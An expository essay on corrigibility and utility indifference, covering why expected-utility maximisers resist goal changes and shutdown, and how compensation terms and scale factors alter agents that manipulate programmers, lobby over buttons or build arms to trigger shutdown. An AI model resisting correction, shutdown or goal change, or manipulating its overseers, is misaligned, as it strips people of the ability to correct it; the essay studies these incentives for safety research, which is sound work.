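# Scale and normalization when an agent is compensated for a change of utility function

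## Utility functions, their arbitrary zero and unit, and paying an agent to change goals

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent with that function prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice by people, and AI safety researchers use them to reason about machines that pursue goals. Such a machine usually has reason to resist when its designers try to replace its utility function. One proposed remedy is to compensate the machine with enough utility that it expects the same total whether or not the change happens. But the old and new functions measure utility in different units, and neither provides a rate for converting one into the other. How much this matters depends on how the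 designers calculate the compensation.

### What the numbers record

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three increasing numbers can represent that ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1000. But numbers that represent only a ranking don't help in choosing between gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

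Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used preferences between lotteries to learn more than the order in which an agent ranks outcomes. In the traveller's case, the choice is between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff, the best outcome, or Amsterdam, the worst. We adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the two options. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 0.75.

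The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem turns this into a general result. It concerns an agent's preferences over all the lotteries that one can build from a finite set of outcomes, and it asks four things of them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
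- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. People sometimes violate the conditions, most famously independence in choice experiments, but this literature assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so the theorem applies to them.

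The theorem also implies that any two utility functions representing the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive number and then adds a constant. The preferences therefore determine the utility function except for two arbitrary choices, which outcome counts as 0 (the zero) and how large a difference counts as 1 (the unit).

The traveller's function u and the function 10u + 7 show what this comes to. Add one lottery to the three cities, with a 4/5 chance of Cardiff and a 1/5 chance of Amsterdam:

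| Option | u | 10u + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 7 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 14.5 |
| Lottery | 0.8 | 15 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 17 |

Both columns put the lottery just above Bangkok, and they would rank any other options in the same order too. The expected value of 10u + 7 is always ten times the expected value of u, plus 7, because the probabilities add up to one. Every option's score is multiplied by ten and then increased by 7, so the order stays the same.

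Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with F = 1.8C + 32. A day of 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day of 10 °C, since the same two days are 68 °F and 50 °F. Conversion does preserve the ratio between two differences. The rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Similarly, the traveller's step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff in either column of the table. This ratio is a fact about the traveller's preferences, but Cardiff's value of 1 or 17 is not, because it depends on the choice of zero and unit.

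Two thermometers measure the same quantity, so anyone can work out the conversion between their scales by dipping both in the same water. The analogy fails for two utility functions that express different preferences, because they have no common quantity from which to work out a conversion.

This is an old difficulty in comparing people's utilities. Suppose two travellers share the ranking above and even agree on the 3/4 lottery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one may see the three cities as running from living hell to a dream come true while the other sees them as running from bad to quite bad, and their preferences would look identical. Those preferences therefore can't settle whether it does more good to send the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok or the other way round. The same problem arises for one person who is unsure which of two moral theories is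 right. Weighing what is at stake under each requires an intertheoretic comparison, but each theory has its own arbitrary unit. A third case is an agent whose designers replace its utility function with another. Here it may help that both functions belong to the same agent, one before the change and one after.

### Why a maximiser resists a change of goal

Let u be the agent's utility function before the change and v its utility function afterwards. While the agent follows u, it judges every plan by u, including the plan of letting someone install v. Once it follows v, it will act to increase v, which will usually leave u lower than if the change had not happened. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it has no special attachment to itself or fear of being altered. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that knowing the designers' intentions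 does not remove this reason. If the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it v all along, it still judges the switch by u, and it now also has a reason to hide that it follows u.

They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Other writers use narrower definitions. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels. Hudson wants corrigible goals because training shapes a goal gradually, and many partly learned goals already give an AI a reason to avoid the updates that would complete the process.

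Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix of penalising resistance, because an agent penalised for deception still gains from misleading its programmers and so has a reason to look for deceptions that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They want a system that gains nothing by resisting, and they study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The utility function u rewards ordinary work, and v rewards shutting down. The agent's overall score follows u if nobody presses the button and v if somebody does. Let c be the number that v gives to a completed shutdown. If we consider v alone, c can be any number, provided that failing to shut down scores lower.

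The combined score depends heavily on c. To illustrate, suppose the work is worth 100 and the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. The agent can give up 5 units of work to talk them out of it, which cuts the chance of a press to one in ten.

- If c is 20, leaving the programmers alone has an expected score of 60 and talking them out of it has 87.5, so the agent interferes.
- If c is 400, and the same effort can raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, then leaving them alone scores 250 and provoking the press scores 369.5. The agent now has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.
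- If c is 100, neither kind of interference pays.

Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent will give something up to prevent the press when c is below some threshold, and to cause it when c is above some threshold. For their simple example, they propose setting c equal to the most that u could yield with the button unpressed. This choice already involves an exchange between two functions with no shared unit. The designers cannot find the right c by studying v, because v is equally consistent with every value of c.

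### The fair price of a change

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treated compensation for a change of goals as a question of price. In *Proper value learning through indifference* (Armstrong, 2014), he imagines a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation, and someone else who wants the money to go to Oxfam. The donor values a pound to Oxfam at a tenth of a pound to the malaria charity, and offers to switch if the other person will give £10 for malaria nets in the donor's place.

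This offer asks for too much. If the other person accepts it, the malaria charity still gets its £10 and Oxfam gets £10 that the donor values at £1, so the donor ends up with the equivalent of £11. The fair price is £9. The donor then values the £9 for malaria nets and the £10 for Oxfam at 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, the same as before, and is indifferent to the trade. The donor should refuse £8 and eagerly accept £10.

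Armstrong applies this to a change of values. The compensation Gandhi should require for becoming a murderer is the difference, judged by Gandhi's current values, between what Gandhi would go on to do and what the murderer would do. The murderer's later satisfaction with the bargain doesn't count. Armstrong wants the agent to be indifferent, expecting neither gain nor loss from the change, with any push towards better values coming from a separate part that the designers control. He thinks it would be dangerous to build an agent that is keen to improve its values, since nobody can predict what it would count as improvement or how it would pursue it.

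Several readers objected in the comments on the post that an agent indifferent to changes of its utility function would also let a saboteur change it, or would ignore random corruption of its memory. Armstrong replied that the designers specify which processes count as legitimate changes, and that the agent is compensated only for those, so it still has its usual reason to defend itself against any other change. I think most of the objection survives in a weaker form, because people can misuse a legitimate process. Armstrong concedes this when he says that an agent with a stupid criterion for changing its utility will change it in a stupid way.

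Designers can compensate a machine without giving it something it values, such as malaria nets, by adding a constant, the compensation term, directly to its utility. This is convenient, but it makes units a concern. In the charity case, one person values both charities, so the rate of a tenth follows from the donor's own preferences and stays the same under any choice of zero and unit. The machine, however, receives the constant just as its utility function changes, and the unit of utility changes with it.

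### Paperclips and staples

An example from a draft by the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrates the worry. An agent makes paperclips, and its utility function u assigns each one a value of 1. It has made 500 and has one period of work left. In that period it will make another 500 paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 500 staples if it lets its designers switch its goal to staples. The new utility function v assigns each staple a value of k. Goldstein sets k at 10, but leaving it as a variable shows what depends on it.

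| | Paperclips | Staples | Old utility u | New utility v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 0 |
| Switch | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500k |

The scale factor k is arbitrary in the sense of the uniqueness result. A staple-maker with k = 10 is no more devoted to staples than one with k = 1 or k = 0.001. All three rank every lottery over staples in the same order, so an observer could not tell them apart by their choices.

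Without compensation, k also has no effect on the agent's resistance, because the agent compares 1000 with 500, both in old utility, and refuses. The same is true of k if the designers pay with real goods, as the other person paid the donor. The old utility gives staples no value, so the fair price is the full shortfall of 500 paperclips, which somebody else would have to make, and calculating it doesn't involve v.

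Suppose the designers carelessly score the agent by whichever utility function it ends up with. Keeping its goal then scores 1000, and switching scores 500k. The agent resists the switch if k is below 2, seeks it if k is above 2, and is indifferent only if k = 2. Its attitude to the switch would therefore depend on k, even though k has no effect on how it makes staples.

Compensation is supposed to remove both temptations. It adds the old utility the agent gives up and subtracts the new utility it expects to get. With k = 10, this puts 1000 units of paperclip value and 5000 units of staple value into one sum, which seems like subtracting a Fahrenheit reading from a Celsius one. If k affects what the compensated agent does, the designers have to find the right exchange rate before they can trust the agent not to act on either temptation, and an agent with any influence over k has a reason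 to use it.

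## How the compensation term works and why exact compensation cancels the unit

If the compensation is exact, the exchange rate between paperclips and staples does not matter. The compensation term subtracts the new utility the agent expects to get. The agent then gets that utility, so the two amounts cancel on average, however much utility the designers assign to a staple. Armstrong arrived at this formula in steps, and his first attempt did depend on the unit.

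### Indifference to a single event

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a group of people who are unsure of an AI's motives, so one of them keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI with explosives if it turns against them. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it did anything suspicious. Armstrong proposed making the AI value an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. If it then decided to defect, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

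The designers could set the two values equal by hand if they knew how much utility the AI would get from defecting. But the trick is only useful when they don't know this, because the AI's utility function is too complicated for them to follow. Armstrong therefore picks a chance event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and arranges for one of them to set off the explosives. He then groups the possible worlds by their history up to the event. Within each group, worlds without the explosion keep their utility. In worlds with the explosion, the utility becomes

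u − (average u in the group with the explosion) + (average u in the group without it).

Suppose that after a particular history the AI expects a utility of 80 without the explosion and 5 with it. The rule subtracts 5 from the utility of every world with the explosion and adds 80, so the average across those worlds is also 80. A world with the explosion that was worth 7 is now worth 82, and one that was worth 3 is now worth 78, so the AI still prefers the first to the second. Armstrong proves that before the event the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of the explosion.

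He prefers a physical chance event to one that is uncertain only because the AI lacks information. The probability of a quantum outcome stays fixed, but with the other kind of event, an AI might work out in advance that the explosives are certain to go off. It would then have to average utility over a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

The unit of utility causes no difficulty here because both averages are in units of u. If the designers double every number in u, both averages double too. The unit becomes a problem when the event changes the utility function itself.

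### A fair price that makes a bad credit

*Proper value learning through indifference*, the 2014 post with the two charities, extends the method to that case. Armstrong has the agent maximise an overall score U, the sum of its current utility function and any constants left over from earlier changes. When the agent switches from u to v, it replaces u with v in the score and adds a new constant.

His first choice for the constant is the fair price from the charity example, which is the agent's loss as u measures it. After the switch, the score is

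U = v + E(u if kept) − E(u if switched) + past constants.

Here E(u if kept) is the amount of old utility the agent expects if it keeps u as its goal, and E(u if switched) is the amount it expects if it switches to v.

Armstrong shows that this is wrong by considering v = u − 10. The two functions express the same preferences, so switching from u to v does not change what the agent does. The two expectations are therefore equal and cancel, but the score is 10 lower after the switch, so the agent resists it. With v = u + 10, the agent is eager to switch and would sacrifice up to 10 units of value to do so.

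That counterexample moves the zero of the new utility. The paperclip-maker shows that the formula has the same problem with the unit. Keeping its goal is still worth 1000. If it switches, the constant is 1000 − 500 = 500 and the 500 staples add 500k, for a total of 500k + 500. The agent therefore seeks the change if k is above 1 and resists it if k is below 1. With k = 10, it expects 5500 from switching. Without the constant, the threshold was k = 2, so adding the constant lowers the threshold to 1 but does not remove it.

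The constant of 500 would be right for an agent that kept judging everything by u. But the agent that maximises U scores outcomes differently after it switches. It receives 500 for the lost paperclips and another 500k for the staples, and nothing in the formula offsets the 500k. Armstrong's diagnosis is that he had calculated the compensation for an agent that maximises u, when he should have calculated it for one that maximises U.

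Compensating an agent with credit in utility therefore requires a different calculation from compensating it with money or changes to the world. As with the malaria nets, a payment has to produce something that u values. Paying the paperclip-maker itself would not do this, because after the switch it would spend the money on staples. Credit in utility is free and can be as large or as negative as the formula requires, but it produces no paperclips. It also works only on an agent built to maximise U. An ordinary paperclip-maker would refuse a credit of a million units, because it would foresee 500 paperclips instead of 1000 and would not count the credit as paperclips.

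### The corrected formula

Armstrong's correction subtracts the expected new utility where the first version subtracted the expected old utility:

U = v − E(v if switched) + E(u if kept) + past constants.

The compensation term is now E(u if kept) − E(v if switched). If v = u + 10, the expected new utility is also 10 higher, so the extra 10 disappears. In the paperclip example, the term depends on k as follows:

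| Scale factor k | New utility expected | Compensation term | Expected total after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 999.5 | 1000 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1000 |
| 2 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| 10 | 5000 | −4000 | 1000 |

The total always equals the 1000 that the agent expects from keeping its goal. When k is above 2, the compensation is negative, so it deducts utility when the agent changes its goal.

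The formula requires an estimate of how much u the agent would get if it kept its goal, even though the change is going ahead. Armstrong reuses the chance event for this. The instruction to change goals passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it (the 2014 post suggests 1 in 10^100), and the agent estimates how much u it would get if the instruction were blocked. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) adds that no further change is allowed after a block, so the agent is estimating what it would achieve if it followed u permanently.

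The 2015 paper proves (Theorem 4.1) that an agent with this formula acts purely to maximise u before the change and purely to maximise v after it, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof uses three lemmas.

Lemma 4.2 concerns an agent that can influence which new goal it gets. Suppose our paperclip-maker can arrange, without losing any paperclips, to become either a staple-maker or a nail-maker. In either case it subtracts the new utility it expects, which leaves E(u if kept). This quantity is the same for both goals, so the agent has no preference between them. One of the options can also be u itself, which makes the agent indifferent to whether its goal changes. A commenter on the 2014 post had worried that an AI would manipulate its programmers into giving it a goal that was very easy to satisfy and scored very highly. Under the corrected formula, the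 agent gains nothing from a higher expected score because the deduction rises by the same amount.

Lemma 4.3 is about preparing for the new goal. Suppose that if the agent orders extra wire before the switch, it will later make 700 staples instead of 500, with no effect on the number of paperclips. The expected new utility and the amount that the formula subtracts both go up by 200k, so the agent is indifferent to ordering the wire. It is equally indifferent to sabotaging its future supply of wire.

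Lemma 4.4 concerns the timing of actions. Suppose the agent can either make 100 extra paperclips today or wait for a chance to make 300 next week, and its goal will change to staples tomorrow. It waits, and next week it makes no paperclips because by then it only cares about staples. Waiting is a blunder as far as paperclips are concerned, but the compensation term credits the agent with the 300 it would have made had it kept its goal. Armstrong wants this result because it means the agent doesn't rush or scheme as the change approaches.

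Another commenter asked why the constants were needed, since the designers could get the same behaviour by making the AI almost certain that each change would never happen. The commenter thought that the usual objections to planting false beliefs applied equally to doctored values. Armstrong replied that his agent has no false beliefs. It knows that the change is likely, but its utility function gives it nothing to gain from using that knowledge. In the 2015 paper he adds that giving a very intelligent system false beliefs could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Under either approach, though, the agent behaves the same way before the change, planning as if the change will never come.

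### Why the zero and the unit drop out

The table above covers one example, but the result is general. To show this, we replace v with kv + d, where k is any positive number and d is any number, and check what the agent does after its utility function changes, what total it expects, and what it does before the change.

After the change, the compensation term is a fixed number, so it adds the same amount to every plan and cannot affect the choice between them. The function kv + d ranks plans in the same order as v, so the agent acts exactly as it would have with v, and the same outcomes follow with the same probabilities. Its expected new utility is therefore k × E(v if switched) + d.

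Now put this into the corrected formula, leaving out past constants. For any particular outcome, the score is

kv + d − [k × E(v if switched) + d] + E(u if kept)

= E(u if kept) + k × [v − E(v if switched)].

The constant d cancels, and the scale factor k multiplies only the difference between the new utility the agent gets and the new utility it expected. That difference averages zero under the agent's own probabilities, so the expected total is E(u if kept), whatever k and d are.

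Before the change, the agent compares plans by their expected totals. A plan's expected total is the u the agent would expect from it if it kept its goal, whether or not the change happens. Neither k nor d appears in that comparison, so neither affects which plan the agent picks. The agent also has no reason to use resources to change k.

The same holds for the units of the old utility. If the designers replace u with mu + n, where m is positive, the agent still ranks its plans in the same order before the change. After the change, u appears only in the constant. The designers can therefore choose the zero and unit of each utility function freely.

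The compensation term does depend on these choices, since it equals E(u if kept) − k × E(v if switched) − d. Two teams that used different values of k would get very different compensation terms for machines that behaved identically. A reader of the 2014 post gave a similar example with the two charities. The donor's original function gives £10 of malaria nets a value of 10. The reader multiplied the whole function by ten, so the same donation had a value of 100. The compensation term was then −90, which brought the total back to 10.

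The sum in the paperclip example is less suspicious than subtracting Fahrenheit from Celsius because the agent subtracts its forecast of the staple value from the staple value it gets, and both are in the same unit. It never converts staples into paperclips. The subtraction is like comparing a Fahrenheit reading with a Fahrenheit forecast. If the forecast is right on average, the average difference is zero degrees, and a difference of zero degrees is zero on either scale.

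The cancellation also holds over a series of changes. Suppose the designers unexpectedly change the staple-maker's goal to nails before it has made any staples. The first switch left a constant of 1000 − 500k. The second adds 500k for the staples the agent would have made and subtracts the expected value of the nails. Making the nails adds that value back on average, so the expected total is 1000 again, as long as the designers use the same k for staples in both places. Armstrong notes that the expected score never changes at a transition. After any number of changes, it still equals what the agent expected from its original utility function at the start.

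### The same correction for rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and tries to maximise their total. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a version of the formula for an agent whose reward function changes at some time t. Immediately after the change, the agent receives a single extra amount, which they call a corrective reward. If we write u and v for the old and new reward functions, their Definition 16 sets it at

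V*(u) − V(v, own policy).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. V*(u) is the most the agent could expect to get from u if it kept pursuing u, and V(v, own policy) is what it expects to get from v given how it will actually behave. Both depend on the history up to the change.

By their Theorem 17, such an agent acts optimally for u until the change and optimally for v afterwards. The second half holds because the agent has by then received the corrective reward and can't influence it. For the first half, suppose the agent is still planning before the change. It adds the v it expects to the V*(u) it expects, then subtracts the forecast of v that it expects to make at the change. Its current expectation of that forecast equals its current expectation of v, so the two cancel. This leaves the expected value of V*(u), which is what the agent would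 get by following its plan until the change and then pursuing u as well as possible, so the plan that maximizes it is the best plan for u.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a robot at a concert. At the entrance, it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people are old enough, and appearance indicates this correctly two times in three. The robot loses 1 point for asking to see someone's ID. In 1% of cases a human checks afterwards, and if the robot was wrong, the human corrects the mistake and the robot loses 1 point. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without one.

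When the robot maximises the sum of the two rewards, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns 0.99 points per person on average, compared with about 0.50 if it judges by appearance. The choice depends on the unit of the second reward. If the designers reduced the reward for a drink to less than 1/297 of a point, the risk of a penalty would outweigh the extra sales, and the robot would judge by appearance.

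With the corrective reward, the value of a drink doesn't affect who gets a wristband. The robot expects to lose 1/300 of a point per person if it goes by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it goes by appearance. At the bar, it still serves whoever has a wristband.

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, observes that one formula covers both changes of reward and changes of policy. The agent should receive the value it expects from the old reward under the old policy, minus the value it expects from the new reward under the new policy. When an operator only interrupts an agent, the policy changes but the reward function doesn't, so both values have the same unit. For some learning methods, such as Q-learning, the difference is zero. Q-learning estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the best available actions will follow, even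 if an operator then forces the agent to do something else, so an interruption doesn't alter its estimates.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest subtracting very slightly less than the full forecast to make the arrangement more stable.

### The shutdown button again

In the earlier shutdown button example, the work was worth 100, and the agent interfered with the button unless the score c for a completed shutdown was close to 100. Getting c right at the start isn't enough. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that later wins the lottery can expect more from its work and gains a reason to prevent the press. If its prospects get worse instead, it gains a reason to cause the press.

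They therefore add a correction to v that depends on the agent's first action, which they call a1:

f(a1) = E(u if nobody presses the button, given a1) − E(v if somebody does, given a1).

The agent's score is u if nobody presses the button and v + f(a1) if somebody does, where f(a1) is the correction. If shutdown scores c = 20 under v, the correction is 80, and if c = 400, it is −300. Either way, shutdown is worth 100, the same as the agent's work. If the agent gives up 5 units of work to influence the programmers, it ends up with 95 whether or not they press the button, so it doesn't try to influence them. If a lottery win raises the value of its work to 150, the correction rises by 50.

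The first action fixes the correction f(a1) before the agent chooses what to do after a press, so f(a1) adds the same amount to every option. The agent therefore chooses by v alone, and we can calculate f(a1) from that choice. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f(a1) depends on what the agent will do after a press and is part of the score that determines what it does.

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that before then it acts exactly like an agent that maximises u and believes nobody will press it. A known drawback of this indifference is that the agent neglects what it will value later, so it won't give up even a tiny amount of u to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Since k drops out, the designers can't fix this by scaling v up.

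Their formula also has a weakness that shows why the time of the calculation matters. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent a u of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected u given no press would be 10. The correction makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 overall if it builds the arm. It therefore builds the arm and is shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

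The correction goes wrong because it uses an average from before the coin landed. If the agent instead calculates its compensation after the coin has landed tails, it uses what it would get from u by continuing after tails, which is 0. The agent then gains nothing from the arm, since it expects 5 either way. Armstrong's chance event has this effect because its odds are the same after heads as after tails. Soares and colleagues likewise note that an agent with a longer series of actions and observations needs a separate correction for every partial history.

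### What exact compensation requires

All these results assume that the agent can calculate the expectations. Armstrong requires that both utility functions are bounded, or at least that the agent can only produce a bounded amount of utility. Otherwise both expectations might be infinite, and their difference would then be undefined.

The expectations must also be the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities in its world, but add that if its estimates differ from the truth, the calculation should use the agent's estimates. The amount that the compensation term subtracts has to cancel the new utility that the agent expects, so both must come from the same forecast, even if a more accurate one exists.

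The agent must make the calculation at the moment of the change, after it has seen all the relevant information. Arbital's *Utility indifference* argues against having the designers choose a scale in advance to make the two utility functions equally attractive, because they can't foresee the best plans the agent will find under each function. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated what happens when designers try this. The agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars earn 1 throughout. In each period, the agent can make ten cars, or make nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

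With those rewards, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5, keeping the agent's lobbying power constant. Below 2 the agent lobbied for delay, above 2 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. At that value, the factory earns as much from electric cars after the press as it did from petrol cars before. But the designers would have to find this number before starting the agent. If people instead chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about the choice. Holtman credits Armstrong's 2015 paper with the idea that the agent can calculate the balance itself when somebody presses the button.

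Even compensation that is calculated correctly and at the right moment removes only the agent's reasons that come from the change itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that always obeys a shutdown order when it is in a certain state, but can take a route around that state. When it shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected from that state onwards had it continued. If the detour would slightly reduce its expected reward, the AI goes through the state and the human can stop it. If the detour would slightly increase its expected reward, perhaps because it can use the button's hardware for something else, the AI takes the detour. In Carey's example, one AI in ten has a sign error in its reward function, and a trivial gain from the detour is enough to make the human's expected result negative.

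Armstrong's theorem would lead us to expect this, because before the change the agent maximises u as if the change will never come, and so it values the button only as hardware it could use for something else. Carey considers compensating the AI for shutting down with as much utility as it could have got by avoiding shutdown altogether. But then the AI is indifferent between the two, and its choice is often undefined. Letting the human break such ties would give them almost every decision that affects the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving the AI any autonomy.

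## When the unit matters again: rescaling, partial compensation, errors and mixed rewards

The scale factor k drops out of the paperclip-maker's calculation only if the compensation term subtracts exactly the new utility that the agent expects to get. Designers might leave out the compensation term and try to balance the two goals by choosing k carefully, or add two rewards together with no compensation at all. They might also subtract slightly too little on purpose, or rely on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In each case, some of the new utility stays in the agent's total, and the agent trades it off against paperclips at a rate that depends on k.

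### Rescaling instead of compensating

If the designers score an agent by whichever utility function it ends up with, the agent is indifferent to the switch when k is 2, because both options are then worth 1000.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* discusses this idea. It is a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the shutdown problem for years. On the page, an imaginary computer scientist suggests a series of fixes for an AI with two utility functions, one for following instructions and one for shutting down. One is to scale the two functions until the AI expects the same utility from each. According to the page, this "can work for a single moment, but not much longer". When the AI has a setback in its work, it expects less utility from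 following instructions but just as much from shutting down, so it now wants somebody to press the button.

The paperclip-maker has the same problem. Suppose half of its wire turns out to be rusty, so that it can make only 250 more paperclips. Keeping its goal is now worth 750, while switching is still worth 1000, so the agent would give up to 250 units of utility to cause the switch. If it instead finds extra wire and can make 750 more paperclips, keeping its goal is worth 1250, and it would give up to 250 units to prevent the switch.

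A setback can also push the agent the other way. If a power cut halves its output of both products, keeping its goal is worth 750, because the 500 finished paperclips still count, but switching is worth only 500, so the agent resists. The designers could restore the balance with a k of 1.5 after the rust or 3 after the power cut, but they would have to notice the setback and work out the new k before the agent acted on the difference. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest, more generally, that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

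On the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied to the supplement's passage under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprinted it. The commenter had thought of a solution within minutes of reading the passage, then found that it was very similar to Armstrong's utility indifference. The commenter thought this fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions at any moment, and found it odd that the book's authors implied the problem was still open.

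In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London. When he arrives, he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. He carries a radio receiver, and if anyone presses the button on the matching transmitter, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. At that moment the device calculates how long each walk would take from where Bob is, and adds or subtracts a payment to keep his expected earnings the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

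Bob's case also shows what is wrong with rescaling. Suppose two hours remain until midnight. The bridge is worth £100 to him and the cathedral £90, so rescaling would mean paying him about £1.11 a minute at the cathedral. Ten minutes later, Bob is 10 minutes from the bridge and 35 minutes from the cathedral. The bridge is still worth £100, but the cathedral is now worth only about £83, so he would pay up to £17 to stop anyone from pressing the button. Ordinary progress towards the bridge was enough to make the two unequal again. Under the commenter's scheme, with the cathedral at its original £1 a minute, the device would pay him £25 if somebody pressed the button now, and he would lose nothing. If the cathedral paid £3 a minute, the device would deduct £125, and he would still expect £100.

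The commenter seems right about the narrow problem. The setback objection defeats a scale that the designers choose in advance, but it does not apply to a payment that the device calculates when the button is pressed. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes an unnamed later idea that amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. That idea gives the AI a reason to frighten its user after every setback, so that presses coincide with setbacks. The earlier agent that built an arm to press its button after an unlucky coin toss had the same reason. Bob doesn't, because the device accounts for the traffic at the time of the press.

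But the book also calls for an AI that would preserve the code for switching its goals and put the same button on any new AI it built. Bob gains nothing from a button press, so he wouldn't spend a minute replacing a dead battery in his receiver.

### Rescaling at the last moment

The objections so far are to the timing of the rescaling. Suppose the designers let the agent calculate the factor itself when the switch happens, and set it at

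k = E(u if kept) / E(v if switched),

where v gives each staple a value of 1. The agent's expected utility after the switch is k × E(v if switched), which equals E(u if kept). This is the same total as with the compensation term. It stays correct after rusty wire or a power cut, because the agent uses whatever it expects at the time. After the switch k is a fixed positive number, so the agent makes staples as it should.

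This method fails when the two expectations have opposite signs. Suppose the new goal is to avoid faulty staples, with a score of −1 for each one, and the agent expects to make 20 of them. Turning −20 into the 1000 it expects from its old goal requires a factor of −50, which reverses the agent's preferences, so that it would try to make as many faulty staples as possible. If the agent expects exactly 0 from its old goal, the factor is 0 and the agent stops caring about staples.

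These failures depend on the choice of zero, which is as arbitrary as the unit. If the designers add 100 to the new utility, the agent expects 80 instead of −20, and a factor of 12.5 works. But if they add a constant anyway, they might as well add the compensation term, here 1000 + 20 = 1020, which works whatever the signs are.

### Leaving a little of the new utility in

Designers might also choose to compensate the agent inexactly. With exact compensation, the paperclip-maker has no reason to protect the arrangement, because it would expect the same 1000 if it rewrote itself as a permanent paperclip-maker.

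Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the expected new utility, where ε is a small positive number. The agent's expected total after switching becomes

E(u if kept) − (1 − ε) × 500k + 500k = 1000 + ε × 500k.

It now expects more from the arrangement than from deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the agent would probably still behave as their theorem requires. But ε × 500k is also a reward for switching, and it depends on the unit. The agent compares it with the paperclips it might have to give up:

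| Scale factor k | Reward for switching when ε = 0.01, in paperclips |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 1000 | 5000 |

When k is 1, the agent would give up at most 5 paperclips to make the switch happen. When k is 1000, it would give up every paperclip it could still make and scrap the 500 it has already made. The designers have left in the same 1% of the new utility in all four rows, so a small ε does not guarantee a small incentive.

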